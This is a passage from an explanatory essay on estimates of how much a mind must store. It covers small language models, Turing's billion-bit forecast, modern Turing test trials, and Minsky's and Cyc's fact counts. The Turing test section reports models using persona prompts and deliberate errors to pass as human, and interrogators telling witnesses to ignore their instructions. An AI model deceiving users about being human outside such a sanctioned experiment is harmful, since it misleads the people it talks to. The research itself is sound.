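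Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, object that the researchers calibrated their scale on tiny in-house networks. They also ask whether density rises simply because developers use more computation to train small models. This is certainly part of the explanation. Meta trained the first LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, and MNN-Pocket's pretraining used 4.1 trillion, nearly 14,000 per parameter. But it can't be the whole explanation, because at six operations per parameter per token, MNN-Pocket's pretraining took only about a fortieth as much computation as GPT-3's.

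Distillation does not automatically raise density. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger models they were distilled or pruned from. Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its parent. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training after pruning.

### What does not shrink

Li found that open models of a fixed size improved faster at reasoning than at recall, a difference that averages over several tests hide. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by 2 percentage points a month, and their MMLU scores rose by 0.6 points. Their scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on Li's own questions barely changed. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a method once and use it on many problems, but must store each arbitrary fact separately.

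Benjamin and Lawrence checked this work and judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the published code did not score answers as the paper said. Correcting both problems cut an early estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, which is another reason to distrust size estimates for closed models. But the flat trend in factual recall held in every check they made, including when they adjusted separately for each company and each model family.

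Individual small models show the same split. MNN-Pocket beats Qwen3-0.6B, a model twice its size, on GSM8K by 54% to 45%, but loses on the corrected MMLU by 44% to 52%. Extreme rounding also seems to reduce knowledge more than reasoning. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* compares Qwen3 8B with a model of the same class that uses about 1.1 bits per parameter. The rounded model scores 5 points lower on GSM8K and 17 points lower on the corrected MMLU. With so few bits, it can't store 2 bits of fact per parameter. But it also scores 15 points lower on a test of using software tools, so rounding doesn't reduce only factual knowledge.

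*MedLLM* (2026) describes a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters whose accuracy is competitive with that of 7-billion-parameter models when the question comes with a passage containing the relevant information. When the model has to answer from memory, its small size limits its accuracy.

### A small core that looks things up

If facts take up most of a model's space and reasoning takes little, a designer could shrink the model by leaving facts out. Andrej Karpathy, who has worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, proposed this in June 2025. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". He discussed the idea again that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026* gives his estimate as roughly one billion parameters,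 with an external memory that the model searches for facts. A billion parameters take up 16 billion bits at full precision, or under 2 billion at PrismML's 1.7 bits each.

The proposal assumes that a network's reasoning can work without its stored facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) tests something close to this by editing trained networks. The researchers estimated how sharply the loss rises when the parameters shift in different directions. The average loss rises steeply when a shift damages something many texts rely on, such as grammar, but barely changes when a shift damages one memorised passage. They then removed the parts of the network that corresponded to the directions with little effect on the loss.

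The edited networks reproduced much less of their training text and got worse at recalling facts. They mostly kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a supplied passage, and in some cases these abilities improved. This supports Karpathy's view, but the edit also made the networks worse at arithmetic. Networks apparently do arithmetic partly from memory, so a core without memorised material might have to use a calculator.

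Other researchers keep facts out of the network from the start. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes models that query a database while generating text. In pretraining, they learn to copy the retrieved facts instead of memorising them. These models predicted text better than standard ones and produced facts much more accurately, with no loss on tests of language understanding. Editing the database changes the models' output without retraining.

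*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) proposes a halfway design called Engram, which supplements the computing layers with a large lookup table for fixed knowledge. The table takes over some of the layers' work, but it is still part of the model, so its bits count towards the total size.

*HRM-Text* (2026) comes closest to building the core. Its compact network does well on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test without the broad factual memory that usually comes from training on trillions of tokens. Its developers suggest pairing the network with a store of facts but have not yet done so.

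The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated so cleanly from knowledge. A model may be able to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, so removing the examples could also remove the skill. He also cites Anthropic research which found that larger models form better abstractions. Given questions about dogs, a small model activates only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also activates patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such broad concepts, a billion parameters may not be enough.

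*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to the worry about examples. An 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on competition mathematics and coding when it could look up worked reasoning procedures, even though its makers had probably trained it on similar material. Comparisons with letting the model think for longer gave mixed results. Some of what looks like reasoning is therefore stored know-how. A core could look that up too, but it would then depend on its library for methods as well as facts.

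The evidence supports moving rare facts out of the network, and small models already handle school mathematics. Whether a billion parameters are enough for harder reasoning is still open, because nobody has built the core Karpathy described and tested it on demanding work.

### What a small model inherits

A small model's size leaves out much of what went into making it. The MNN Team had much larger models add explanations and reasoning steps to its small model's training text, then trained the small model on the output of four teacher models. PrismML also started from an existing model to make its small files. Its *Ternary Bonsai 27B Mlx 2bit* states that the first-generation 27-billion-parameter model derives from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and has the same architecture.

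Li found signs that such borrowing is common. When two models from different companies both get an obscure question wrong, their answers almost never match. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o and models from three other companies in 36% to 50% of such cases. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained it on text written by several other models. The evidence is not conclusive, because Benjamin and Lawrence warn that differences in answering style can distort comparisons between companies.

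Critics can therefore argue that 1.4 billion bits understates what it takes to solve half of the GSM8K problems, because others first used trillions of bits to find out what to store. Nobody could have written that file in 2020, although any laptop had room for it.

But most of the old estimates concerned how much a finished mind has to hold. Like a distilled model, an adult inherits a great deal, from teachers, books and evolution, and nobody adds the teacher's memory to the pupil's when asking how much the pupil knows. By that standard, a distilled model that succeeds does so at its own size, without counting its teacher's, and it is fair to use it to test Turing's figure or an estimate of human memory.

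The objection is stronger against estimates of what it takes to produce a mind, such as a lifetime's input, because those estimates should count the training text and the teacher models. It also matters for predictions that infer an early date from a small requirement, because today's small models came after the large ones and learned from them.

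## Turing's billion bits

The Manchester computer that Turing was programming in 1950 could store about 165,000 bits. He thought ten million bits was already practicable. The billion bits he allowed for the imitation game was about 6,000 times the Manchester machine's capacity.

Turing thought a lack of storage explained much of what people found unimpressive about machines. He wrote that complaining that a machine's behaviour has little variety is just a way of saying that it can't store much. Until shortly before then, machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare.

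### Where the figure came from

The paper supports the billion with a series of judgements, not a derivation. Turing started from unsourced estimates that put the brain's capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits, and leaned towards the low end. He believed that people use only a very small fraction of this for "the higher types of thinking", and that most of the rest probably holds visual impressions. A billion is a tenth of his lowest figure. He added that it should be enough "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a blind opponent would ask little that depends on visual memory.

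For comparison, Turing put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at two billion bits. Everything his machine stored, including its program, would therefore have to fit in half that space. His estimate for the machine depends heavily on the fraction of the brain that does the thinking, and he offered no evidence for that fraction.

### Writing the program or teaching it

Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. He worked out that about sixty people could write what the game needed in fifty years:

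60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

The estimate assumes that people work weekends and, as Turing noted, that none of their work is thrown away. With 250 working days a year, a billion digits would take eighty people fifty years. Turing concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

His alternative was to program a child's mind and educate it. He supposed a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. In that case, programmers would need to write only the mechanism, and teaching would fill the sheets. He assumed teaching would take about as much work as educating a human child.

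Turing did not expect experimenters to get the mechanism right the first time. They would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to correct it. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine.

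### How much rewards can teach

Turing had taught a few things to a simple machine that learned from rewards and punishments. But he saw that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to discover the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". The poem has forty lines and over a thousand letters. At about one bit per letter, which is within Shannon's range for English, even a perfect guesser would need more than a thousand questions and would receive a blow for about half of them.

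The pupil therefore also needs what Turing called "unemotional" channels. The teacher could use rewards to train it to obey orders in some language, and those orders would then greatly reduce the number of rewards needed.

The same limit applies to the reinforcement learning that developers now use after pretraining. A model may write thousands of tokens while attempting a mathematics problem, but the only feedback it gets is whether the answer was right. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts this as about one bit per attempt. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so it could learn at most about 320,000 bits. The researchers froze the model's 8 billion parameters and trained only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter. Training an adapter with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model.

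By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. Its parameters take up about two million times as many bits. Ordinary text is a far richer source of information, providing about three bits per token in pretraining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

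*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the add-on to 13 parameters, or 208 bits. With reinforcement learning, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a table elsewhere in the paper gives the same model a starting score of 88%. That table also shows a larger gain on competition problems, from 30% to 54.5%. A mathematics course would not fit in 208 bits, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and reinforcement learning only got the model to use it.

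Turing's limit does not apply to every kind of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines notes that an algorithm that also trains the model to predict its observations could learn much more from each attempt.

### The forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game well. In this game, an interrogator questions a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Playing well meant that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore have to win at least 30% of the time, compared with the 50% it would win if the interrogator guessed at random.

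*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. Turing's criterion was stricter. In his original game, a man pretends to be a woman while a woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and it passes if the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In most modern trials, both witnesses claim to be human, and a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

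### The trials

A chatbot arguably met the 30% threshold in June 2014. Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at a University of Reading competition, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014). One of the 30 judges wrote in Communications of the ACM that the format was five sessions of five minutes, each with a human and a chatbot side by side. Five chatbots took part, so each judge probably met Goostman once, and about ten of them judged it to be the human. With so few verdicts, the true share of judges it would fool could have been from about 20% to 50%. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), critics also objected that the persona excused the chatbot's odd answers.

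Language models did much better in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players facing a bot guessed wrong 40% of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a smaller public test in which GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, and GPT-3.5 in 20%.

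Jones and Bergen followed this with a controlled trial of 500 people, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Each interrogator talked to one witness for five minutes and decided whether it was human. They judged real humans to be human only 67% of the time. This format is easier for a machine than Turing's, because the interrogator has no human to compare it with. In earlier trials that included a human for comparison, interrogators identified older language models over 90% of the time.

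Jones and Bergen then ran the full three-party game, first reporting the results in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes. The typical conversation across the 1,023 games had only eight messages, so the researchers later ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each.

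Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the game in Finnish, with no time limit. They had predicted that the model would fail, because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and little colloquial Finnish.

| Trial | Format | How often interrogators took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Reading competition, 2014 | 5 minutes, human alongside | Eugene Goostman 33% |
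| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | 5 minutes, one witness | GPT-4 54%, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 5 minutes, human alongside | GPT-4.5 73%, Llama 3.1 405B 56%, ELIZA 23% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 15 minutes, human alongside | GPT-5 59%, Llama 3.1 405B 56%, ELIZA 17% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | No time limit, human alongside | ChatGPT 5.2 44%, with 8% undecided |

ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and its low scores show that interrogators were not just guessing. But among the online workers in the five-minute games, it won 27% of the time, close to Turing's 30%. Reaching that threshold is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, and parity with humans is much more convincing.

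The winning scores in English depended on a prompt telling the model to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. With only a minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its five-minute games and Llama 38%. Both overall figures are above Turing's threshold, but against the undergraduates both models fell just below it. In the Finnish trial, the model wrote its own prompt from the instructions given to human players. Judges there often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which misled them. With only 36 games, that trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the model and people.

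Turing anticipated this kind of acting. He expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in his sample dialogue the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by a hundred. He also imagined questions about chess and sonnets, but in the three-party trial only 12% of the five-minute games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, so a trained interrogator might well do better than the average one Turing specified.

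Turing wanted written answers so that tone of voice would not give the machine away. Speech still seems harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time.

### How far off he was

Turing's billion bits referred to storage capacity, so the Comparable figure for a language model is the storage its parameters take up at 16 bits each. Llama 3.1 405B is the smallest model of published size known to have met his threshold in a live test where the interrogator questioned a human and the model side by side. Its parameters take up 6.5 trillion bits, so by this measure Turing's estimate was 3.8 orders of magnitude too low. If the first success was instead GPT-4's, in a test where the interrogator questioned only one witness, the estimate was 4.0 to 4.5 orders of magnitude too low. That range reflects estimates of GPT-4's storage,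 which run from about 10¹³ bits to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's figure of 3 × 10¹³.

Turing's estimate is off by less if the test is weaker. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read group discussions and tried to pick out those written by humans, but they could not question the writers. They succeeded 61% of the time overall, and less often when the alternative came from Llama 3 70B, which takes up 1.1 trillion bits.

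These scores probably exaggerate Turing's error. Jones and Bergen chose the models that performed best in a pilot study, not the smallest that would pass. A player who makes small talk and pretends not to know much also doesn't need to store many facts. MNN-Pocket, at 1.4 billion bits, can solve half of the GSM8K problems. No published trial seems to have tested such a small model in the game, so we don't yet know whether a billion bits are enough.

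Turing was much further off about speed. He thought machines probably didn't need to be any faster, because their parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells do. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 800 billion operations to produce one token. The Manchester machine carried out fewer than a thousand instructions a second, so one token would have taken it more than 25 years. Even MNN-Pocket would have needed about a week per token on that machine. Turing was presumably imagining a program that consults a small part of its memory at each step, whereas these networks use every parameter for every token.

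By 2000, as Turing had predicted, an ordinary home computer had about a billion bits (125 megabytes) of memory. But no program was ever declared to have passed the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition that ran from 1990 to 2020. Goostman's disputed result came 14 years after Turing's date. Language models met his threshold in 2023 in tests where the judge questioned a single witness. In 2025 they met it in the game he described, where the judge questions a program and a human side by side, which was about 75 years after his prediction instead of fifty.

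Turing was right that the machine should be taught rather than programmed entirely by hand. At his pace, sixty programmers would need almost 300,000 years to write Llama's 6.5 trillion bits. Its developers instead wrote a comparatively short program and let training set the parameters, and they can't fully explain how the resulting model works internally. Training took far more words than any child hears, so Turing underestimated how much teaching the machine would need.

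Turing was also right that a pupil needs more than rewards. Models get most of their information from text and much less from the rewards that come later in training. Once a model can follow instructions, a page of English can change its behaviour without further training, as when the persona prompt raised Llama's win rate from 38% to 56%.

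## Counting the facts a mind needs

Other researchers wanted a more direct method than Turing's guesses at fractions of the brain. They listed the kinds of thing an ordinary adult knows about, guessed how many facts belong under each, and added up the results. Because the total was in facts instead of bits, builders could also use it to estimate how much they would have to type in. This mattered because most AI researchers of the 1960s to 1980s expected to write a machine's knowledge by hand. One team, on a project called Cyc, wrote knowledge by hand for about forty years, so the method was tested in practice long before capable language models existed.

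### Minsky's sums

In 1968 Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI project at MIT, published a count of the facts a person needs for ordinary common sense, leaving out specialised knowledge. It appeared in his introduction to the collection *Semantic Information Processing*. His list included the properties of things and of space, the uses of a few thousand objects, and hundreds of facts about each of hundreds of organisations. He also allowed thousands of facts about tens of people, hundreds about hundreds of people, and tens about thousands of people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) quotes the passage at length in *What Computers Still Can't Do* to attack it.

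He then looked for an upper limit by searching his own memory. He could find fewer than ten areas in which a person has more than ten thousand "links". Nor could he find a hundred things about which he knew a thousand facts, or a thousand things with a full hundred links each. All three limits multiply to the same number:

10 areas × 10,000 links = 100,000
100 things × 1,000 facts = 100,000
1,000 things × 100 links = 100,000

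Minsky concluded that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for "a very great intelligence". He told unconvinced readers to multiply the figures by ten, so his estimates range from 100,000 to 10 million.

Minsky's three limits don't keep the total down to 100,000. Someone who knew fifty facts about each of 20,000 things, spread over a few hundred areas, would stay within all three and still know a million facts. People easily recall the subjects they know best, so his method misses the many subjects they know a little about.

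Some critics thought the facts couldn't be counted. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a boy finds his toy box. Readers know the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit in a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need endless such facts, and that the number people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus, also a critic of Minsky, thought this went too far, since a machine can derive new facts from the ones it has. A count therefore needs to include only the facts a machine can't derive, and their number depends on how well it reasons.

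Minsky (2005) adapted his old argument 37 years later in *Common Sense*, a draft book chapter. A typical person knows thousands of words, each linked to as many as a thousand other items, and hundreds of uses and properties of thousands of objects. From figures like these, he estimated that a person knows perhaps a million things in each important realm, such as the physical or the social. He found it easy to think of a dozen realms but hard to think of a hundred, so a machine that reasons like a human might need only "a few dozen millions" of items.

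His own figures for the social realm add up to less than a million. He allowed thousands of things about each of tens of people, hundreds about each of hundreds, and tens about each of as many as a thousand. If that means 3,000 things about each of 30 people, 300 about each of 300, and 30 about each of 1,000, the total is 210,000.

Between 1968 and 2005, Minsky raised his count for ordinary reasoning by about two and a half orders of magnitude, using nearly the same argument. By the later estimate he had seen the results of Cyc, which he says inspired many of the ideas in that part of the chapter.

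### The plan for Cyc

The most successful AI programs of the early 1980s were expert systems, which applied hand-written if-then rules to narrow jobs such as medical diagnosis. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many such jobs. But an expert system had no knowledge outside its own job. In their example, a skin-disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

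Douglas Lenat had met a similar limit in his own research. His program AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and searched for interesting new concepts. AM and its successor, Eurisko, made some surprising discoveries and then stopped making new ones. Lenat compared the programs to a campfire too far from the trees to start a major blaze, and blamed the small amount of knowledge they started with.

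In 1984 Lenat began building Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to encode the articles in a one-volume desk encyclopaedia, together with everything its writers had assumed their readers already knew.

The first article they tried was about coke, the fuel made by heating bituminous coal without air. They described coke in a "frame", a record with named slots for properties such as colour, ingredients and use. Then they moved each fact to the most general frame for which it held. For example, almost everything they had written about irrigation was true of transport in general, so they moved it there. They could then quickly describe evaporation, clouds and rain as further kinds of transport.

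Next they wrote down what the article left unsaid, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke and that fuels store energy for later. Another unstated fact was that people make coke and use it to extract metal from ore, so the metal must be worth more than the coke and the ore. They also looked for gaps between sentences, as in "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news, partly from knowing that the deaths of famous people get wide publicity.

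The encyclopaedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat's team sorted them into about 400 types and planned to encode one article of each type themselves. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained workers would do the rest by copying the most similar article and editing it, for instance turning pewter into Britannia metal. At one paragraph per worker per day, the arithmetic was simple:

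30,000 paragraphs ÷ 1 a day = 30,000 days, or 150 person-years of 200 working days

This leaves out the researchers' own, slower work on the first 400 articles and on about half of the common sense.

The plan depended on later articles needing few new common-sense frames. In autumn 1985, a typical new article still required dozens. The team guessed that the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, so the last 25,000 would need only about 2,500 new frames. They wrote that if the rate did not fall, they might need new ways of organising the knowledge to stop it from exploding in size.

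### Three sums that came to a million

Two years later, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, estimated the size of the finished project. They thought fewer than a million frames would be enough for a significant gain in performance, and that the work would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They thought a million was about all that people know, and cited three recent estimates that they called independent: Cyc's own, one from a Japanese electronic dictionary project, and one from Minsky.

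| Quantity with a known size | Guessed multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 encyclopaedia articles | 30 frames per article | 900,000 |
| 200,000 dictionary words | 1 frame in each of "a few languages" | 1 million, if there are five languages |
| About 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 | 4 lasting memories an hour | 800,000 |

Each result depends on a guess, which makes their agreement less impressive. The encyclopaedia estimate is 300,000 frames at 10 per article and 3 million at 100. The dictionary sum counts the same word again in every language, although a person needs only one concept of a dog. Minsky's hours include sleep, and leaving out eight hours a night would reduce his total to about half a million. Some of those memories would also be useless to a shared knowledge base because, as Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves point out, much of what a child learns concerns its own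 home, family and friends.

The estimates weren't really independent either. The paper credits a series of meetings with Minsky and others for many of its ideas, and the Japanese project supplied its information in a personal communication. People who have discussed a target with each other can easily choose multipliers that reach it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also knew that counting brain cells and their connections, or counting the pixels in mental images, gave much larger numbers. They set both methods aside because nobody knew how connections store memories and psychologists disagreed about whether mental images are real pictures. Those were sensible reasons, but nobody knew how many frames an article needed either. Dreyfus quotes another passage in which Lenat says the knowledge base would have to be 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than a typical expert system. For a system of 300 rules,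 that means 3 million to 30 million rules.

They even argued that Cyc could manage with 20% to 50% of the million. They reasoned that a listener who fails several times in a row to recognise what you mention knows too little for a conversation, but one who recognises about a third of it may know enough. They admitted that this assumed useful knowledge is spread evenly, and proposed to settle the question by building the knowledge base and seeing how big it got.

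### Thirty million assertions

By 1995 the Cyc team had spent about 100 person-years. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reports roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written assertions about them. Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. Its knowledge base had not levelled off at the few thousand frames of the 1985 plan.

The 1995 figures give about ten hand-written assertions per concept, so the million frames of 1987 correspond to roughly ten million assertions. Lenat used that number in a slogan, "Intelligence is ten million rules", which appears in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article about him.

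MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported in March 2016 that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for use, after 31 years of development. Liu's April 2025 essay *Cyc* gives the final totals as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Liu found no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, makes this harder to judge. The blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the essay at length, including Liu's remark that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough.

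The project took ten times the labour estimated in 1987 and four times the money, ignoring inflation. It failed, so these figures don't show what success would have required. Lenat and Feigenbaum were about right to expect that the speed of hand-coding would stay fairly constant as the knowledge base grew. If people wrote most of the assertions by hand, the totals work out at 10,000 per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 over the whole project.

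### From facts to bits

Lenat's counts can be compared with a language model only after a conversion into bits, which has to be rough. A simple assertion, such as that the colour of coke is grey, links three concepts. Picking one concept out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so three take about 50. A rule that links six concepts takes about 100. Allowing 100 bits for every assertion, Cyc comes to:

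30 million assertions × 100 bits = 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 375 megabytes

The same rate of 2 bits of fact per parameter gives a size for the other estimates. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for common sense, so its capacity for facts is a suitable comparison. If GPT-4 has 634 billion parameters, as its score on Li's questions suggests, it could store about 1.3 trillion bits of fact.

| Estimate | Assertions | Bits | Orders of magnitude below GPT-4's capacity |
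|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary common sense (1968) | 100,000 | 10⁷ | 5.1 |
| Very great intelligence (1968) | 1 million | 10⁸ | 4.1 |
| Cyc's target of a million frames (1987) | 10 million | 10⁹ | 3.1 |
| Humanlike reasoning (2005) | about 30 million | 3 × 10⁹ | 2.6 |
| Cyc as built | 30 million | 3 × 10⁹ | 2.6 |

Cyc's target works out to a billion bits, the same as Turing's estimate, although Lenat reached it by a different method. Minsky's 2005 count is close to the 4 billion bits he calculated a person would memorise in a lifetime at the rate the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured.

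The last column makes the old estimates look worse than they probably were. It uses GPT-4's capacity, which the model may not fill. GPT-4 also knows a great deal of law, medicine and chemistry, which Minsky deliberately left out. An estimate of 3 billion bits for common sense seems quite generous next to the 14 billion bits or less that Allen-Zhu and Li estimated for English Wikipedia and textbooks.

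Small language models are further evidence that size alone doesn't explain Cyc's failure. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.5 billion parameters, so at 2 bits each it can hold about 3 billion bits of fact, the same as Cyc. Yet it can answer a wide range of questions in plain English, and it scores over 60% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. MMLU isn't a test of common sense, and Cyc has no published score on it.

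### Why more facts did not help

Cyc ended up with about three times as many facts as its designers estimated it would need. Lenat could reply that the true number was higher still, and no experiment can rule that out. He does seem to have guessed too low at first, since the list of common-sense facts kept growing long after he expected it to be complete. But if the count had been the only mistake, Cyc should have become noticeably more capable as it grew from one million assertions to thirty million, and there is no public evidence that it did.

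A better candidate is the way Cyc used its facts. In 1985 the team assumed that AI had understood enough about representation and inference "for many years". In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum added that intelligence needed no new kind of reasoning mechanism, because methods of reasoning are just more knowledge. Yet Cyc had to find the few relevant assertions for each question. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that pairing a million entries allows a trillion one-step inferences. Thirty million entries allow 900 trillion, and almost all of those are useless.

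Lenat knew that search slows down as a knowledge base grows, often explosively. He proposed waiting until Cyc was finding good analogies slowly, then studying how people narrow down the search and adding that knowledge too. Dreyfus objected that rules about which facts to use are themselves more facts to search through, and that people usually find it easier to recall something about a subject the more they know about it. Language models avoid the problem because a model like Llama 3.1 405B does the same amount of computation for each token however many facts it learned in training. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Stephen Wolfram, who develops mathematical software, concludes that Cyc showed the need for more than logic. He calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself.

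The belief in a threshold did the most damage because it was the reason for entering facts by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a graph of three ways to gain knowledge. Hand-coding is steady, while learning from text and learning by discovery start slowly and speed up as the machine's knowledge grows. They concluded that people should hand-code until the machine had enough knowledge to learn faster by reading. They expected this to take about a decade, and thought another decade of reading could give the machine human-level breadth and depth of knowledge.

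The evidence for this was that AM and Eurisko had stopped finding anything new, but those programs may have lacked something other than knowledge. Language models have since learned language, facts and common sense together from text, without hand-coding.

Lenat and Feigenbaum were right, though, that a learner who starts with almost nothing learns slowly. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, far more than any computer of 1987 could have processed. Typing in facts by hand may well have been the faster method then. They didn't foresee that machines would get vastly faster at processing text while people's typing speed stayed the same.

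### Know-how

Dreyfus's more fundamental objection was that Minsky, by counting facts, had assumed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, when much of it is skill. To recognise a chair, you need a sense of how bodies bend, why people get tired and what furniture is for, and none of this divides naturally into items.

Dreyfus's longest example is giving presents. Handing back an identical object immediately means refusing the gift. A return gift has to be different and come later, but not too late. People who grew up with the custom rarely consult a rule about this. They can also invent a new kind of gift that others recognise as exactly right, which no existing list of facts would cover. Even a complete list of rules would need further rules for when each one applies, and those would need rules in turn. Dreyfus took this regress from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

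Dreyfus's brother Stuart added an account of how people acquire skills. Chess beginners follow explicit rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster usually just sees the right move. Edward Feigenbaum had argued that people still follow the rules they once learned, but unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this is like supposing that cyclists who learned with training wheels still use invisible ones.

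Lenat had two main answers. The first was that Cyc only had to reason about people who ride bicycles or choose presents, not do these things itself, so a description of perception, emotion and movement "down to some level of detail" would be enough. The second came from his team's experience of encoding encyclopaedia articles, where most of the unstated knowledge turned out to be facts about other concepts, not procedures. Most of what you need to know about coke, for instance, is true of fuels in general. This evidence is weak because the team found the unstated knowledge by introspection and wrote it down, so they could only find knowledge that people can put into words.

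In a television programme about AI, Lenat gave Cyc a 60% chance of success. The programme presented Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample to Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, feelings, social skills and an imagination, and that she may have needed these to learn from books.

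Language models have proved each man partly right. Dreyfus was right that hand-written facts and rules were a dead end. He also saw the appeal of neural networks, which learn from examples instead of rules, although he wondered whether their early successes would generalise. But GPT-4 got full marks for common sense without a body, so a system can learn much more from text than he expected. He could still reply, as LeCun does, that answering questions about the world is different from coping with it.

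His objection applies to estimates in facts, because a list of facts leaves out whatever people can do but can't put into words. Even if Minsky's and Lenat's totals are about right for facts, they are too low by an unknown amount as estimates of everything a mind stores. The objection doesn't apply to estimates in bits, because a network's parameters store skills and facts together, and anyone can measure their total size without separating the two.

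### The methods Minsky doubted

In his 2005 chapter, Minsky also considered ways for a machine to acquire knowledge without hand-coding. One was a "baby-machine" that learns from experience, like Turing's child machine. He wrote that researchers had tried this several times, but that each machine eventually stopped making progress, probably because it failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge.

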